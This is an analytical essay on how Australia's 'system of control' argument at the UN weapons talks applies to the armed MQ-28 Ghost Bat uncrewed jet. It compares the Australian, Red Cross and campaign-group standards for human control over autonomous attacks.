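# Human control over the MQ-28 Ghost Bat: testing Australia's "system of control" argument

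## The aircraft, the UN talks and the basic terms

The MQ-28 Ghost Bat is an uncrewed jet that Boeing designs and builds in Australia to fly alongside the crewed aircraft of the Royal Australian Air Force (RAAF). It is 11.7 metres long, somewhat shorter than most fighters, and carries sensors, electronic warfare equipment or weapons, depending on the mission. It first flew on 27 February 2021, and the RAAF plans to bring it into service in 2028. Since December 2025 it has fired an air-to-air missile and dropped a guided bomb in tests.

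Australia has taken a distinctive position in the United Nations talks on weapons that can choose their own targets. In a 2019 working paper, it argued that people control such a weapon through a "system of control", a chain of measures that runs from design and testing through legal review to commanders' orders. On this view, human control does not depend only on a person at the trigger. The Ghost Bat is a concrete case that outsiders can use to test this argument.

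### The aircraft and its three versions

The MQ-28 is what air forces call a collaborative combat aircraft, or "loyal wingman". A crewed fighter or radar aircraft directs one or more cheaper uncrewed jets, which can fly ahead of it to look for the enemy, jam radars or shoot. In the Australian Department of Defence's transcript *Press Conference, Sydney* (2025), Air Marshal Stephen Chappell, the Chief of Air Force, listed the expected gains: more aircraft in the fight, more firepower for the crewed jets, and a better chance that their crews survive. Ground crew can change the MQ-28's whole nose section to fit different sensors. *ILA 2026* (Jennings, 2026) reported that Boeing's product board at the Berlin air show gave a range of 2,000 nautical miles, a top speed of Mach 0.9 and a ceiling above 40,000 feet.

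An operator on the ground or aboard another aircraft gives the Ghost Bat a task, and its software does the flying, so one person can direct several. Chappell said that during 2025 an operator in an E-7A Wedgetail, the RAAF's airborne radar and command aircraft, controlled two Ghost Bats at once. Pat Conroy, the Minister for Defence Industry, said at the same press conference that he wanted at least three uncrewed aircraft for every crewed combat aircraft. The RAAF flies roughly a hundred crewed fighters and jamming jets, so the ratio implies about 300 uncrewed aircraft, though not all of them need be Ghost Bats. Australia has ordered far fewer, but the goal matters for human control because each person would oversee more aircraft than a pilot does now.

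Boeing develops the aircraft in numbered versions called blocks.

| Block | Aircraft | Purpose | Main differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8, all built | Development and testing | Commercially available satellite navigation; missile carried externally |
| 2 | 9 (three funded in February 2024, six ordered in December 2025) | First operational version | New navigation system, simpler wing edge, easier maintenance |
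| 3 | 1 ordered; Boeing plans to build it in 2027 | Later production and export | Larger wing, internal weapons bays, control beyond line of sight |

That makes 18 aircraft, and Breaking Defense's *Aussies buy seven more MQ-28 Ghost Bat CCAs following live-fire demo* (2025) gives the same total. Older reports can confuse the count because Boeing was under contract for ten Block 1 aircraft. A Defence spokesperson said in February 2024 that it had built eight, according to Kadidal's *Australia funds three MQ-28A Block 2 aircraft, key systems*, and later counts have stayed at eight. The first Block 2 was still in ground testing in February 2026, according to C4ISRNET's *Australia prepares for next batch of Ghost Bat warplane buddy drones* (2026). It was flying by June, when Blocks 1 and 2 together had made more than 150 test flights.

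C4ISRNET also reported that the RAAF was on course for ten operational Ghost Bats by 2028. Reaching ten requires counting all nine Block 2 aircraft and the single Block 3, which ministers described as a prototype in the Australian Department of Defence's *Funding boost for Australian-made Ghost Bat* (2025). The 2028 date also deserves some caution, because in 2023 the aircraft was due to enter service in 2024–25. The commitment is firmer now that it is backed by a contract. Boeing (2025) announced A$754 million to deliver, develop and support seven aircraft over three years, with an operational capability by 2028. The government's larger figure of about A$1.4 billion also covers sensors, command systems and ground infrastructure.

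The differences between blocks matter for judging human control because the RAAF would go to war with later versions than the one that fired the missile in December 2025. That aircraft must have been a Block 1, since no Block 2 had yet flown. Block 2's airframe is close to Block 1's, and Aviation Week's *Boeing Touts MQ-28 Maturity As CCA Market Develops* described Block 2 as the operational version of the test aircraft. Block 3 is a bigger change. Its wing is 25% larger, its maximum take-off weight rises to 12,000 pounds (5,400 kg), and it can carry two AIM-120 missiles or four small bombs internally, according to D'Urso (2026), in *Boeing Unveils New Capabilities for MQ-28 Ghost Bat*.

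Two other Block 3 features affect who decides what. Control beyond line of sight lets an operator direct the aircraft past the range of a direct radio link, which puts the person farther from the attack and makes the connection depend on relays. The new software also follows a US government standard that lets each customer choose its own mission autonomy, weapons and command arrangements, so two air forces could fly the same airframe with different amounts of decision-making left to the machine. A good result in a Block 1 test is some evidence about the basic approach, but it cannot establish how much a Block 3 operator will decide.

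### How the aircraft came to carry weapons

Christopher Pyne, then Australia's defence minister, unveiled a model of the aircraft near Melbourne on 27 February 2019, exactly two years before its first flight. Boeing called it the Airpower Teaming System. Boeing (2019) described "smart teaming with existing military aircraft" and a concept demonstrator that it would build with the Australian government. The trade outlet AIN (2019) more bluntly described an unmanned combat air vehicle that could escort valuable aircraft such as airborne radar planes. The aircraft received the name Ghost Bat in 2022, after an Australian bat that hunts in groups.

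In July 2024 Defence appeared to back away from arming the Ghost Bat. Nelson (2024), in *No weapons for the Ghost Bat as drone program shifts to recon*, relayed a report in *The Australian* in which a government source said that Defence had shelved plans for a "killer drone" after Boeing lost a US competition for autonomous combat jets. The source added that a reconnaissance role would face fewer hurdles because an unarmed aircraft would not require "rules of engagement" for its weapons. Rules of engagement are the orders that tell forces when, where and against whom they may use force. If the source was right, officials understood that arming the aircraft would bring command obligations, and saw those obligations as a drawback.

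Ministers did not confirm the report of a cancellation, which rested on one unnamed person, but their first answers did not quite rule it out. On 24 July, Matt Thistlethwaite, the Assistant Minister for Defence, described the aircraft as part of a reconnaissance and surveillance programme. He then said that it could be armed in the future and that such "decisions will be made in the future" (Kadidal, *Australia keeps options open on Ghost Bat*). Two weeks later, Conroy said that commentators had "gotten the wrong end of the stick" (Defence Connect, *Australia still interested in MQ-28A Ghost Bat strike capability, says Conroy*, 2024). The official position in mid-2024 was that reconnaissance came first and that the government had not yet decided about weapons.

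Work on the air-to-air capability began with a decision at the Avalon air show in March 2025 and took just over eight months, Boeing's programme director Glen Ferguson told Breaking Defense. On 8 December 2025 a Ghost Bat destroyed a target drone with an AIM-120, a medium-range missile that RAAF fighters already carry. Using an existing missile made the task easier, but eight months is still a short time to arm a new kind of aircraft and work out who authorises its use. On 9 December Conroy announced that the aircraft would enter RAAF service. He said all of them would be able to carry missiles, so that an adversary who saw one could not tell whether it was there to watch or to shoot.

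The aircraft then flew abroad. *MQ-28 logs first international flights in allied airspace* (Dukes, 2026) describes three flights from Point Mugu in California, and in June a Ghost Bat joined the multinational exercise Valiant Shield in the Northern Mariana Islands. Its role has also widened. Under the government's 2026 investment plan, the fleet's tasks include strike and missile defence as well as sensing and electronic warfare, according to Australian Aviation's *Government pledges $34bn+ to RAAF over next 10 years*. On 1 December 2026, Australian Defence Magazine's *Boeing MQ-28 Ghost Bat successfully executes first air-to-ground strike* (2026) reported the aircraft's first attack on a ground target, with a small guided bomb. Human control matters more for ground targets, because civilians will often be near a bomb dropped on land but seldom near an interception over a test range or open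 sea.

### The UN convention and its expert group

Australia made its argument in talks held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons whose effects are excessively cruel or indiscriminate. Its limits are set out in separate protocols on particular weapons, such as landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Campaigners for a protocol on autonomous weapons often cite the laser ban, which states added in 1995 before any army had used such lasers widely. The first meeting on autonomous weapons took place in Geneva from 13 to 16 May 2014, with delegations from 87 countries. According to *Autonomous weapon systems, international law and meaningful human control*, an article published by the Australian Army's research centre, "meaningful human control" emerged there as a major theme, and five European states (Austria, Croatia, Germany, Norway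 and Switzerland) pressed for a rule that people must control each attack. In 2016 the treaty's members set up a standing forum, the Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in 2017. Despite its name, it consists largely of national delegations of diplomats, lawyers and officers. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and campaign groups also attend. The group agreed eleven guiding principles in 2019, the year of Australia's paper. In 2023 the members asked it to draft elements of a possible instrument by their 2026 review conference.

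The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a text. The group's principles are not legally binding, and a working paper submitted to it is a statement of national position. Nobody at the talks inspects the Ghost Bat or certifies that Australia practises what its paper describes, so Australia's account of its controls needs evidence from elsewhere.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

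States have argued for more than a decade about how to define an autonomous weapon system. A common working definition is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. The ICRC used a similar definition in 2014, which focused on autonomy in the "critical functions" of acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets. Autonomous navigation alone does not meet this definition, so a drone that flies itself falls outside it if a crew chooses the target and fires by remote control.

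Most of the difficulty lies in the word "select". Suppose an operator decides that a radar track is an enemy aircraft and orders a Ghost Bat to intercept it and shoot it down. The software may plan the route, choose the firing position and guide the missile, but a person has selected the target. Now suppose the operator clears the Ghost Bat to attack any hostile aircraft that enters a stated area during the next hour. The software then selects which aircraft to attack, so the Ghost Bat is acting as an autonomous weapon system, even though a person launched it, drew the area and set the time. The airframe could be identical in both cases, so whether the Ghost Bat is an autonomous weapon depends on the software loaded, the permissions in force and the order given, and can change from one mission to the next.

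Militaries and campaigners often describe these arrangements by a person's place in the decision "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding and attacking. Human Rights Watch helped spread the terms.

- **In the loop:** a person must approve each attack. The crew of an MQ-9 Reaper drone watches a target on video from a ground station, and no missile leaves the aircraft until the crew fires it.
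- **On the loop:** the system can attack by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. The Phalanx gun on many warships, including Australia's Hobart-class destroyers, has an automatic mode in which it detects an incoming missile and opens fire. A sailor can hold its fire, but has only seconds to do so.
- **Out of the loop:** the system selects and attacks with nobody approving or supervising the individual attack. Israel's Harpy, a small loitering munition, flies to an area, searches for radar signals and dives on an emitter that matches its settings.

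People also choose the area, the launch time and the kind of radar a Harpy will target. The states in Geneva disagree about whether such earlier decisions amount to enough control over the attack, and Australia's chain of measures gives those decisions considerable weight.

The terms are useful, but they describe a person's position and leave out what the person knows. According to New Atlas' *Boeing's Ghost Bat drone drops first precision bomb over California*, Boeing stressed that a human stayed in the loop throughout the Ghost Bat's bomb test and that the aircraft could not release the weapon until its operator authorised it. That is a meaningful restriction on the aircraft, but it does not show whether the operator had studied the target for an hour or for ten seconds, whether the operator or someone else had identified it, or what would have happened if the operator had wanted to call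 off the attack after approving it. A Reaper crew may watch a building for a whole day, while an operator aboard an E-7A may have much less time and a symbol on a screen, built from another aircraft's radar, yet both are in the loop.

*Autonomous weapon systems, international law and meaningful human control* quotes a submission in which Defence told a Senate inquiry around 2015 that a trained operator would stay responsible whenever its semi-autonomous systems used lethal force. That commitment is important, but someone can be responsible for an attack without having chosen its target or seen the evidence for it. Assessing human control over a Ghost Bat attack therefore requires knowing which decisions a person makes, when, and with what knowledge.

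## What Australia told the UN about its system of control

Australia argues that people make most of the decisions that count as human control well before an attack. It put this in writing for the Group of Governmental Experts' meeting in Geneva from 25 to 29 March 2019. The chair had asked delegations how people control existing weapons with autonomous functions "over different stages of their life cycle". According to Digital Watch's record of the opening session, *UN GGE on LAWS* (2019), his examples included missiles, air defence systems, loitering weapons and mines.

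Australia's paper, "Australia's System of Control and Applications for Autonomous Weapon Systems", is the second working paper that Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2019 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2019) lists for the session. It is a companion to a 2018 Australian paper on the legal review of weapons. Its central idea is a system that is built step by step, "embedding controls into military processes and capability at all stages", from design to use. Australia told the meeting that this would keep people accountable for what the weapon does.

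The paper also had a diplomatic purpose. *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security & Defence* (Devitt and Copeland, 2021) cites a 2020 Australian Defence Force (ADF) concept document that described the two papers as an attempt to show that existing humanitarian law is enough to regulate present and foreseeable weapons. Australia concluded in 2019 that states that meet their existing legal obligations did not yet need a specific ban. By describing the controls it already had, Australia was therefore also arguing against new ones. This does not make the account wrong, but it is best read as a government's description of how its system ought to work.

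Defence has kept to the idea. It later told a parliamentary subcommittee that a "system of controls", made up of layered governance, policies and procedures, covers all its technologies, including autonomous weapons (Parliament of Australia, *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons related issues*). *From hardware to algorithms* (Veñegas, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Defence's chief data officer and an AI strategist were still explaining how autonomy could change military decisions while commanders remained accountable.

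### The nine stages

Devitt and Copeland name nine stages. Lauren Sanders, who served in the Australian Army as a signals and legal officer and now researches the law of new weapons, also counts nine in *Bridging the Legal Gap Between Principles and Standards in Military AI* (2024). Devitt's *Meaningful Human Command* (2023) sorts the same material into five groups, followed by evaluation, and describes what happens in each. It adds that Australia's system calls for an auditable trail of decisions. Most of that trail would be paperwork that armed forces already produce, such as test reports, certificates and orders.

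**Stage one** is the legal and policy framework. Parliament and the government decide which treaties Australia joins, what its own law allows and what kinds of force it should buy, often before a particular weapon exists. Sanders points to white papers, strategic reviews and AI strategies as typical sources of guidance. Most of these documents are public, but they are very general. In 2024 Sanders noted that Australia had not yet published its principles for responsible military AI. It has since issued a policy, which Assaad and Goussac (2026), in *Australia's new military AI policy comes at a crucial time*, found closer to a statement of intent. Guidance can also change quickly, as when the Ghost Bat's official role went from reconnaissance to strike within two years.

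The second stage is design and development, when Defence officials and the manufacturer's engineers decide what the weapon will be able to do and where forces are likely to use it. Devitt's summary covers the security of the code, built-in limits and safeguards, and the interface between person and machine. The interface determines how much an operator can learn about a target during an attack, and Devitt wants commanders to help develop it. This stage produces requirements, design documents and software, which Defence and its contractors have commercial and security reasons to keep private.

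The third stage is testing, evaluation and review. Engineers check the software, measure how reliably the system performs and identify its limitations. Lawyers decide whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances, as Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires. The record should include test reports and a legal opinion.

Somebody must also decide how well a weapon has to perform to pass review. Sanders compares this with testing a bullet, where reviewers need to know how often it hits a target at a given distance. For an autonomous weapon, they must also judge whether the software correctly recognises the objects it may attack, and whether it can tell when to abort because something else has come within range of the blast. She treats the required standard as a policy choice that Australia had not yet made.

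**Stage four: acceptance, training and certification.** The military accepts the weapon into service, and the people who will use it learn how it works and what the law requires of them. Acceptance documents and individual qualifications record this. The operational Ghost Bat has not yet completed this stage.

In the fifth stage, **pre-deployment selection**, planners follow strategic guidance from the government and senior commanders to choose weapons for a possible operation, and they record the choice in their plans.

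In stage six, planners set the **weapon use parameters**, which are the limits within which the weapon will operate. These are fairly simple for a rifle. For an aircraft that can select targets, they might include a block of airspace, a start and stop time, a list of target types and a minimum distance from airline routes. The people who write these limits may make many of the choices that a pilot would otherwise make in flight, so this stage matters far more for an autonomous weapon than for an ordinary one. The limits are recorded in operating instructions and in the settings that crews load into the aircraft.

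**Stage seven: pre-deployment certification and training.** The force prepares for the particular operation and shows that it is ready. Devitt groups this stage with the government's approval to deploy. The National Security Committee of Cabinet, which the Prime Minister chairs, gives that approval, according to *Australian Defence Force's legal and ethical responsibilities for the use of force* on The Forge, Defence's professional education site. Ministers would therefore decide whether to send Ghost Bats to a conflict, but would probably never see the individual engagements. Training records and Cabinet papers document the stage, though the public cannot see the Cabinet papers at the time.

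**Stage eight: strategic and military controls for the use of force.** This stage is the closest to the attack. The Chief of the Defence Force issues rules of engagement for each operation, and commanders at every level must make sure that their forces comply, according to the Australian Department of Defence. Targeting directives and specific authorisations add further limits. The Australian Defence Force's *ADDP 3.14 Targeting* (2022) states that the Chief wants visibility and control of targeting because a single tactical action can have a disproportionate strategic effect. Any human approval of the shot also belongs to this stage. Its records are orders, target approvals and communications logs. An outsider could learn more about a particular attack from this stage than from any other, but Defence does not release the details of its rules of engagement.

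Stage nine is **after-action evaluation**, in which commanders and investigators examine what happened and feed the lessons back into the earlier stages. This cannot help anyone already harmed by a bad attack, and it helps people control later attacks only if the system recorded enough for them to reconstruct the earlier one. Devitt and Copeland describe a method from Defence scientists for recording the people involved, the software and the chain of events, so that an organisation could "rewind" a decision. Defence had not adopted the method as policy when Devitt and Copeland wrote.

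### The argument, step by step

Australia's argument has a simple structure once the stages are in place:

1. Armed forces already control force through many layers of decisions.
2. Each layer rules out some of what a weapon could otherwise do.
3. Together the layers can rule out so much that whatever the weapon still does will be lawful and within the commander's intentions.
4. People control a weapon if they keep its actions within those bounds.
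5. People can therefore control an autonomous weapon even if nobody approves each attack.

The claim that layers already exist is the easiest to accept. Sanders gives the example of a soldier firing a rifle, a decision that follows many others. The government chose to buy the rifle, testers confirmed that it performs as expected, lawyers accepted its normal use, instructors taught the soldier its limitations, and orders specify when the soldier may fire. E-International Relations' *Guiding Principles for the Development and Use of LAWS*, by an international group that met in Canberra in April 2019, notes that several air forces use the same control procedures for their crewed and remotely piloted aircraft. The group expected that autonomous aircraft would need only incremental changes.

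However, neither example covers a weapon that selects its own target. The soldier with the rifle has received the earlier decisions as training and orders, and applies them to what is in front of the sights. The pilot of a remotely piloted aircraft does the same through a camera. When the weapon selects the target, nobody does this, and the earlier layers of control have to work without their usual final step.

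Devitt and Copeland distinguish legal, policy, technical and professional controls, which do not all work equally well after the change. A technical limit, such as a lock that prevents weapon release outside a set area, works whether or not anyone is watching. Rules of engagement depend on a person who understands them. To restrain software, they must first be turned into settings it can check, and phrases such as "hostile intent" are hard to translate. Devitt and Copeland accept that programmers can encode only legal rules that are clear enough, and lawmakers sometimes leave rules vague on purpose.

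Whether the layers can rule out *enough* is therefore an empirical question, and the answer will vary between weapons and missions. Showing that the layers exist does not settle it. Sanders makes this criticism in a different form. She thinks the approach is useful but says it mostly reframes procedures that modern militaries already follow. That makes it easy to adopt, and a force could do so superficially, without asking what autonomy changes. If every weapon that has passed through procurement counted as being under human control, the phrase "human control" would not tell us much.

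Defining control as keeping a weapon within bounds is a choice about what the word should mean, and many states reject it. Under this definition, Sanders writes, a fully autonomous system with the right design choices and deployment limits could lawfully carry out lethal strikes with no human intervention after the decision to deploy it. This is in tension with Foreign Minister Penny Wong's more recent statement to the UN Security Council, in September 2025, that "decisions of life and death must never be delegated to machines" (Byrne 2026, *Red Lines & AI Warfare*).

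Someone could reconcile the two by saying that the people who set the limits have already made the life-and-death decision, so nobody has delegated it. I doubt most of Wong's listeners understood her that way. Byrne, who wants new international rules, doubts that Australian policy will hold to the line Wong drew.

### The test of an ordinary guided missile

Guided missiles are a fair test of this argument because armed forces have used them for decades, and few people say that a pilot who fires one has lost control of it. The AIM-120 is the obvious missile to use, since the Ghost Bat has fired one.

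In a typical shot, a pilot sees a radar track, decides from the aircraft's sensors and reports from others that it is an enemy aircraft, and fires. The missile flies towards the point where it should meet the target, and the launching aircraft can send it updates on the target's position. Near the end, when the pilot may already be flying the other way, the missile switches on its own small radar. It then steers itself to the target without anyone approving the final turn, and a fuze sets off the warhead.

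This supports Australia on one important point, that control does not have to be continuous. In the last part of its flight, the AIM-120 finds and follows an object by itself, and people rely on decisions they made earlier, many of them well before the pilot's. Engineers worked out how far from the predicted point the missile's radar would search, testers measured how often the missile went astray, and commanders wrote rules about firing near friendly aircraft. If human control required a person to steer until impact, the AIM-120 and most other modern missiles would not qualify.

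The comparison is much weaker on the choice of target. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), adapting a scheme by the roboticist Noel Sharkey, set out five levels of human involvement, from most to least:

- A person selects the target and starts the attack.
- A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
- A program selects a target and a person must approve the attack.
- A program selects and attacks while a person supervises and can abort.
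- A program selects and attacks, using goals that people set in advance, with no further human involvement.

The pilot in the example is at the top of the list. The missile does a great deal by itself, but the pilot chose the target aircraft a short time before. A Ghost Bat cleared to choose its own targets within an area would be on one of the last two levels. Both weapons act without a person for a while, but the pilot knows which aircraft is under attack and the Ghost Bat's operator might not.

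Some missiles fall in between. Crews can fire the Harpoon, an anti-ship missile that Australia has used for many years, along a bearing without knowing exactly where the target is. The missile then switches on its radar and attacks a ship that it finds. Firing it this way can be reasonable on a stretch of ocean that is empty except for one enemy warship, but reckless across a shipping lane. It depends on whether the crew has good grounds to believe that everything the missile might find is a lawful target.

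I think the most useful result of the comparison is that decisions taken in advance can amount to control over an attack when they leave the weapon with only acceptable targets and the situation will not change much before it strikes. An AIM-120 shot usually meets both conditions because the pilot has chosen the aircraft and the missile arrives soon afterwards. On an hour-long patrol, both conditions have to hold for the whole hour. If a Ghost Bat's operator designates each target, the case is close to that of a fighter pilot, though with a longer delay between the decision and the launch. If the software selects targets across a wide area, the comparison with the missile does little to show that a human controls the attack.

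### Limits on a class of attacks and control over one attack

The main objection to Australia's argument is that people who act at the design, testing and planning stages cannot judge a particular attack, because they do not know its circumstances. They can only set limits on a whole class of attacks.

At the same March meeting, Richard Moyes of Article 36 (2019), a campaign group named after the treaty provision on weapon reviews, distinguished "control by design" from "control in use". Control by design concerns how a system functions in the abstract. Under the US policy directive on autonomous weapons, for example, it consists mainly of legal review and technical evaluation meant to make the weapon reliable and predictable, according to *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020). These qualities are valuable, but they describe how the weapon behaves over many uses.

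Suppose tests find that the software identifies enemy aircraft correctly 98 times out of 100. Over 50 attacks, the force should expect about one mistake. The designers, testers and planners can know this figure and decide that it is acceptable, but they cannot know which attack will be mistaken. Someone who examines each target before the attack has at least a chance of catching the mistake.

The 98% figure would also hold only in conditions like those of the tests. Devitt gives the example of a sensor that reports 95% confidence that it has found an enemy truck. A commander might reasonably trust the reading in ordinary conditions, but an adversary may have put out cardboard cut-outs to fool the sensor, or fog may make every vehicle look like a truck.

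The law adds to the difficulty because it applies to each attack. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), in every attack forces must distinguish military objectives from civilians, take feasible precautions and satisfy the rule of proportionality, which compares the expected harm to civilians with the expected military advantage. Sanders notes that the military value of a strike changes with the time, the place and the wider situation. A planner who approves a class of attacks in advance cannot weigh the harm to refugees who arrive the next day.

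Australia's best reply is that the planner can rule out such cases. Sanders describes how limits set at programming or deployment could stop software being used for strikes where proportionality depends on factors it cannot properly assess. An air force could allow autonomous attacks only over open sea, only against military jets and only for twenty minutes. Tighter limits leave less room for surprise, and at some point approving a class of attacks is nearly as good as approving each one. The reply is strong for empty places and short periods. It is weaker elsewhere, because people must foresee which situations the software will misjudge, or the software must detect that it is in one. Devitt warns that such detection may be an intractable problem.

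Another reply is that critics expect too much of the person at the trigger, whose approval may be hurried or poorly informed. Digital Watch's *The human element in decisions about the use of force* reports wide agreement that control should mean more than being able to abort an attack at the last moment. Assaad, Dorsey and Renic ask in *Safety, Legal and Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* whether operators on a battlefield full of sensors can remain more than "morally inert actioning devices".

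On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, one of them with an AIM-120. All 26 people aboard died. The pilots had flown past to identify the helicopters by eye, and the crew of a radar aircraft was supposed to keep track of friendly traffic. Neither the pilots nor the layers of control above them prevented the mistake. Sanders worries about this weakness in any system with many stages, where each person can assume that legal compliance is someone else's problem. The example supports Australia's view that the whole chain matters, but it gives no reason to think that the chain would have done better without the pilots.

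Australia has also argued from military self-interest. The Australian mission in Geneva referred to the "logical impossibility" of uncontrolled or unpredictable systems having military utility. Commanders do not want weapons that attack their own side, but an unreliable weapon can still have military utility. One that picks the right target nineteen times out of twenty could be very useful in a major war, especially if the twentieth target were civilian, because destroying it would do the user little military harm. A weapon can therefore be useful to a commander without complying with the law.

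None of these replies requires Australia to give up human approval of individual attacks. The system of control allows a person to approve every shot at stage eight but does not require it. IPRAW, an international panel of researchers on autonomous weapons, similarly told the UN group that autonomous functions do not rule out human control during an operation. The hard cases arise when the operator cannot intervene because the link has failed or events move too fast, so control depends entirely on limits set earlier.

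According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the group's chair was still asking in 2025 whether people can exercise judgement and control indirectly, before a system selects its target.

### A checklist for the Ghost Bat

Sanders concluded that Australia's approach was a useful framework, but that Australia still had to add specific standards. Without agreed standards, an outsider can still ask what each stage would have to deliver for a particular aircraft. The table below lists these questions for the Ghost Bat. Its last row covers the gaps between stages, because a limit found in testing is useful only if the people who write the orders learn about it.

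| Stage | Question | Evidence that would help answer it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Legal and policy framework | Which attack decisions does Australia require a person to make? | A published rule that names the decisions |
| 2. Design and development | What can the software do during an attack without a new command, and which limits can it not override? | A description of its functions and locks, with a demonstration |
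| 3. Testing, evaluation and review | Did testers and lawyers examine the version that will go to war, with its weapons and in realistic conditions? | Test results, and the date and scope of the legal review |
| 4. Acceptance, training and certification | What must operators know about the aircraft's limitations before they qualify? | A training standard and a decision to accept the aircraft into service |
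| 5. Pre-deployment selection | For which missions may commanders choose the Ghost Bat, and which are off limits? | Doctrine or a statement of approved roles |
| 6. Weapon use parameters | Who sets the area, duration and target types, and who can widen them during a flight? | Operating procedures, or an account of a mission |
| 7. Pre-deployment certification and training | Has the crew rehearsed with the software and limits that it will use? | Exercise reports |
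| 8. Controls for the use of force | Who selects the target and authorises the weapon, with what information, and can they call off the attack? | A detailed account of an actual engagement |
| 9. After-action evaluation | Could an investigator reconstruct what the people and the software each did? | A description of the records, or a published investigation |
| Between stages | Who checks that a limit set at one stage still holds at the next? | A named office or officer with that duty |

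The importance of each question depends on whether an operator or the software selects targets. If an operator selects and authorises each target, the answer at stage eight is the best evidence of control over that attack, and the other stages show whether the operator had a reliable aircraft and sound orders. If the software selects targets, the main evidence is the parameters at stage six and the tests that show whether the aircraft stays within them.

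Test teams plan each test shot in advance, on a cleared range and against a known target. A successful shot therefore provides some evidence about design, testing and weapon release, but much less about the choice of missions, the rules of engagement or the pressure on an operator in a war.

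## Which standard of human control to apply

No binding rule specifies how much control a person must have over a Ghost Bat's attacks. Governments, the Red Cross and campaigners have proposed different tests, and the same mission can pass one and fail another. Two kinds of mission show how the tests differ: a **designated attack**, in which the operator picks the target, and an **area patrol**, in which the software spends an hour picking targets from the hostile aircraft in a stated area. Few people deny that a designated attack can be under human control. The disagreement is mostly about area patrols, though campaigners also have doubts about some designated attacks.

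### Australia's test: compliance by any mix of measures

Australia's test is the least prescriptive. When the UN's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) met online in May 2025, Australia's delegates said that neither treaties nor customary law imposes a separate duty to keep a weapon under human control (Varella, 2025, *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS*). They said that control is a means of complying with the law of war, and that a person need not always exercise it while the weapon is selecting and engaging its target.

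The delegates also separated control from judgement. They used "control" for the measures that determine a weapon's effects, such as design choices, tests and mission parameters, and "judgement" for decisions in the chain of command, including the decision to use a particular weapon in a particular operation. On an area patrol, the software limits and the area's boundaries would count as control and the commander's decision to send the aircraft as judgement, so people could exercise both without looking at the target.

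To pass this test, a Ghost Bat would need a legal review before use, and each of its attacks would have to satisfy the rules on distinction, precautions and proportionality. An area patrol could pass if its limits were tight enough. A single unlawful attack would be a failure, however many controls came before it. But outsiders can check little in advance, because Australia decides which measures are enough and publishes few of them.

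It also partly changes the question, because lawfulness and control are different things. A pilot who deliberately bombs a hospital has full control of the weapon but breaks the law. The United Kingdom linked the two more closely at the same meeting. Its delegates accepted that the law of war does not expressly require human control, but called control essential to compliance, because people must be able to make informed judgements about a weapon and control its effects. The argument in Australia's 2019 paper, that attacks are lawful because of a chain of human measures, seems to depend on something like the British view.

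### The Red Cross position

The ICRC set out its position in May 2021. It asked states to ban two kinds of autonomous weapon: those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that target people directly. For all other autonomous weapons it proposed a combination of limits:

- **Targets:** only objects that are military objectives by nature.
- **Duration, area and scale:** small enough for a person to exercise judgement and control over a specific attack.
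- **Situations:** places without civilians or civilian objects, for example.
- **Supervision:** a person who can intervene in time and switch the weapon off.

The phrase "by nature" would affect which targets the Ghost Bat's software could choose. A fighter jet or a tank is a military objective because of what it is. A bridge, a lorry or a house can become one because of how the enemy uses it, and a sensor may not supply the knowledge of the situation needed to recognise that use. Under the ICRC's limits, the software could choose to attack a fighter but not a house that it had classified as a headquarters.

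These limits apply only to autonomous weapons, so a designated attack falls outside them. An area patrol would need a target list confined to aircraft such as fighters and bombers, a small block of airspace clear of airliners, a short period of clearance to attack, and an operator who can follow events and call off an attack. If the radio link failed, the operator could no longer supervise, so the aircraft would have to stop choosing targets. The ICRC gives no figure for the permitted time or area. An hour over a wide area of sea looks too long, but people applying the limits in good faith could disagree about whether twenty minutes is too long.

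The ICRC and Australia are closer than their public positions suggest. According to Varella, the ICRC's delegates said in May 2025 that a person need not have direct physical control at all times, provided that people control the weapon's effects through prohibitions and restrictions. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that the expert group, which includes Australia, concluded in 2023 that states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations.

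Australia and the ICRC disagree on whether such limits are compulsory and whether live supervision has to be one of them. Australia treats both as dependent on context, while the ICRC wants them in a treaty. Before the group's last session, in August and September 2026, the ICRC (2026) again recommended banning the direct targeting of people and restricting targets to objects that are military objectives by nature.

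### Meaningful human control

Campaigners want a person to decide where, when and against what a weapon uses force. *Australia and Autonomous Weapons* (2025), by SafeGround, which coordinates the Stop Killer Robots campaign in Australia, lists the Ghost Bat among the projects that it says create a need for clear limits. The paper proposes a treaty with a general duty to maintain meaningful human control. The treaty would ban weapons that target people and weapons that nobody can use with such control. The second ban would cover any system if people cannot limit where or how long it operates, or cannot predict or understand what triggers it. Other autonomous weapons would remain legal, subject to duties on decision-making, technology and operation.

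SafeGround's scheme therefore does not automatically rule out a patrol with narrow limits. Human Rights Watch takes a stricter view of timing. At the May 2025 meeting, it said that people should exercise control "at the time of attack, not long before", because someone has to judge proportionality on the facts at that moment. It added that a kill switch's usefulness depends on how much time the operator has to use it. An hour-long patrol would fail this test unless a person judged each target and approved the attack before the Ghost Bat carried it out.

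Meaningful human control is also the standard that an attack approved by a person is most likely to fail. The Australian Human Rights Commission told a parliamentary inquiry that the human in the loop must be informed, actively scrutinise the machine's output, and know about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. An E-7A operator with little more than a symbol on a screen might not meet this standard. The Ghost Bat would need a display that gives the operator grounds for a decision, time to make it, and a way to call off the attack. The Interagency Institute, which also took part in the May meeting, said that control is meaningful only while the pace of operations stays within human cognitive limits. This is harder to ensure when one person directs several aircraft.

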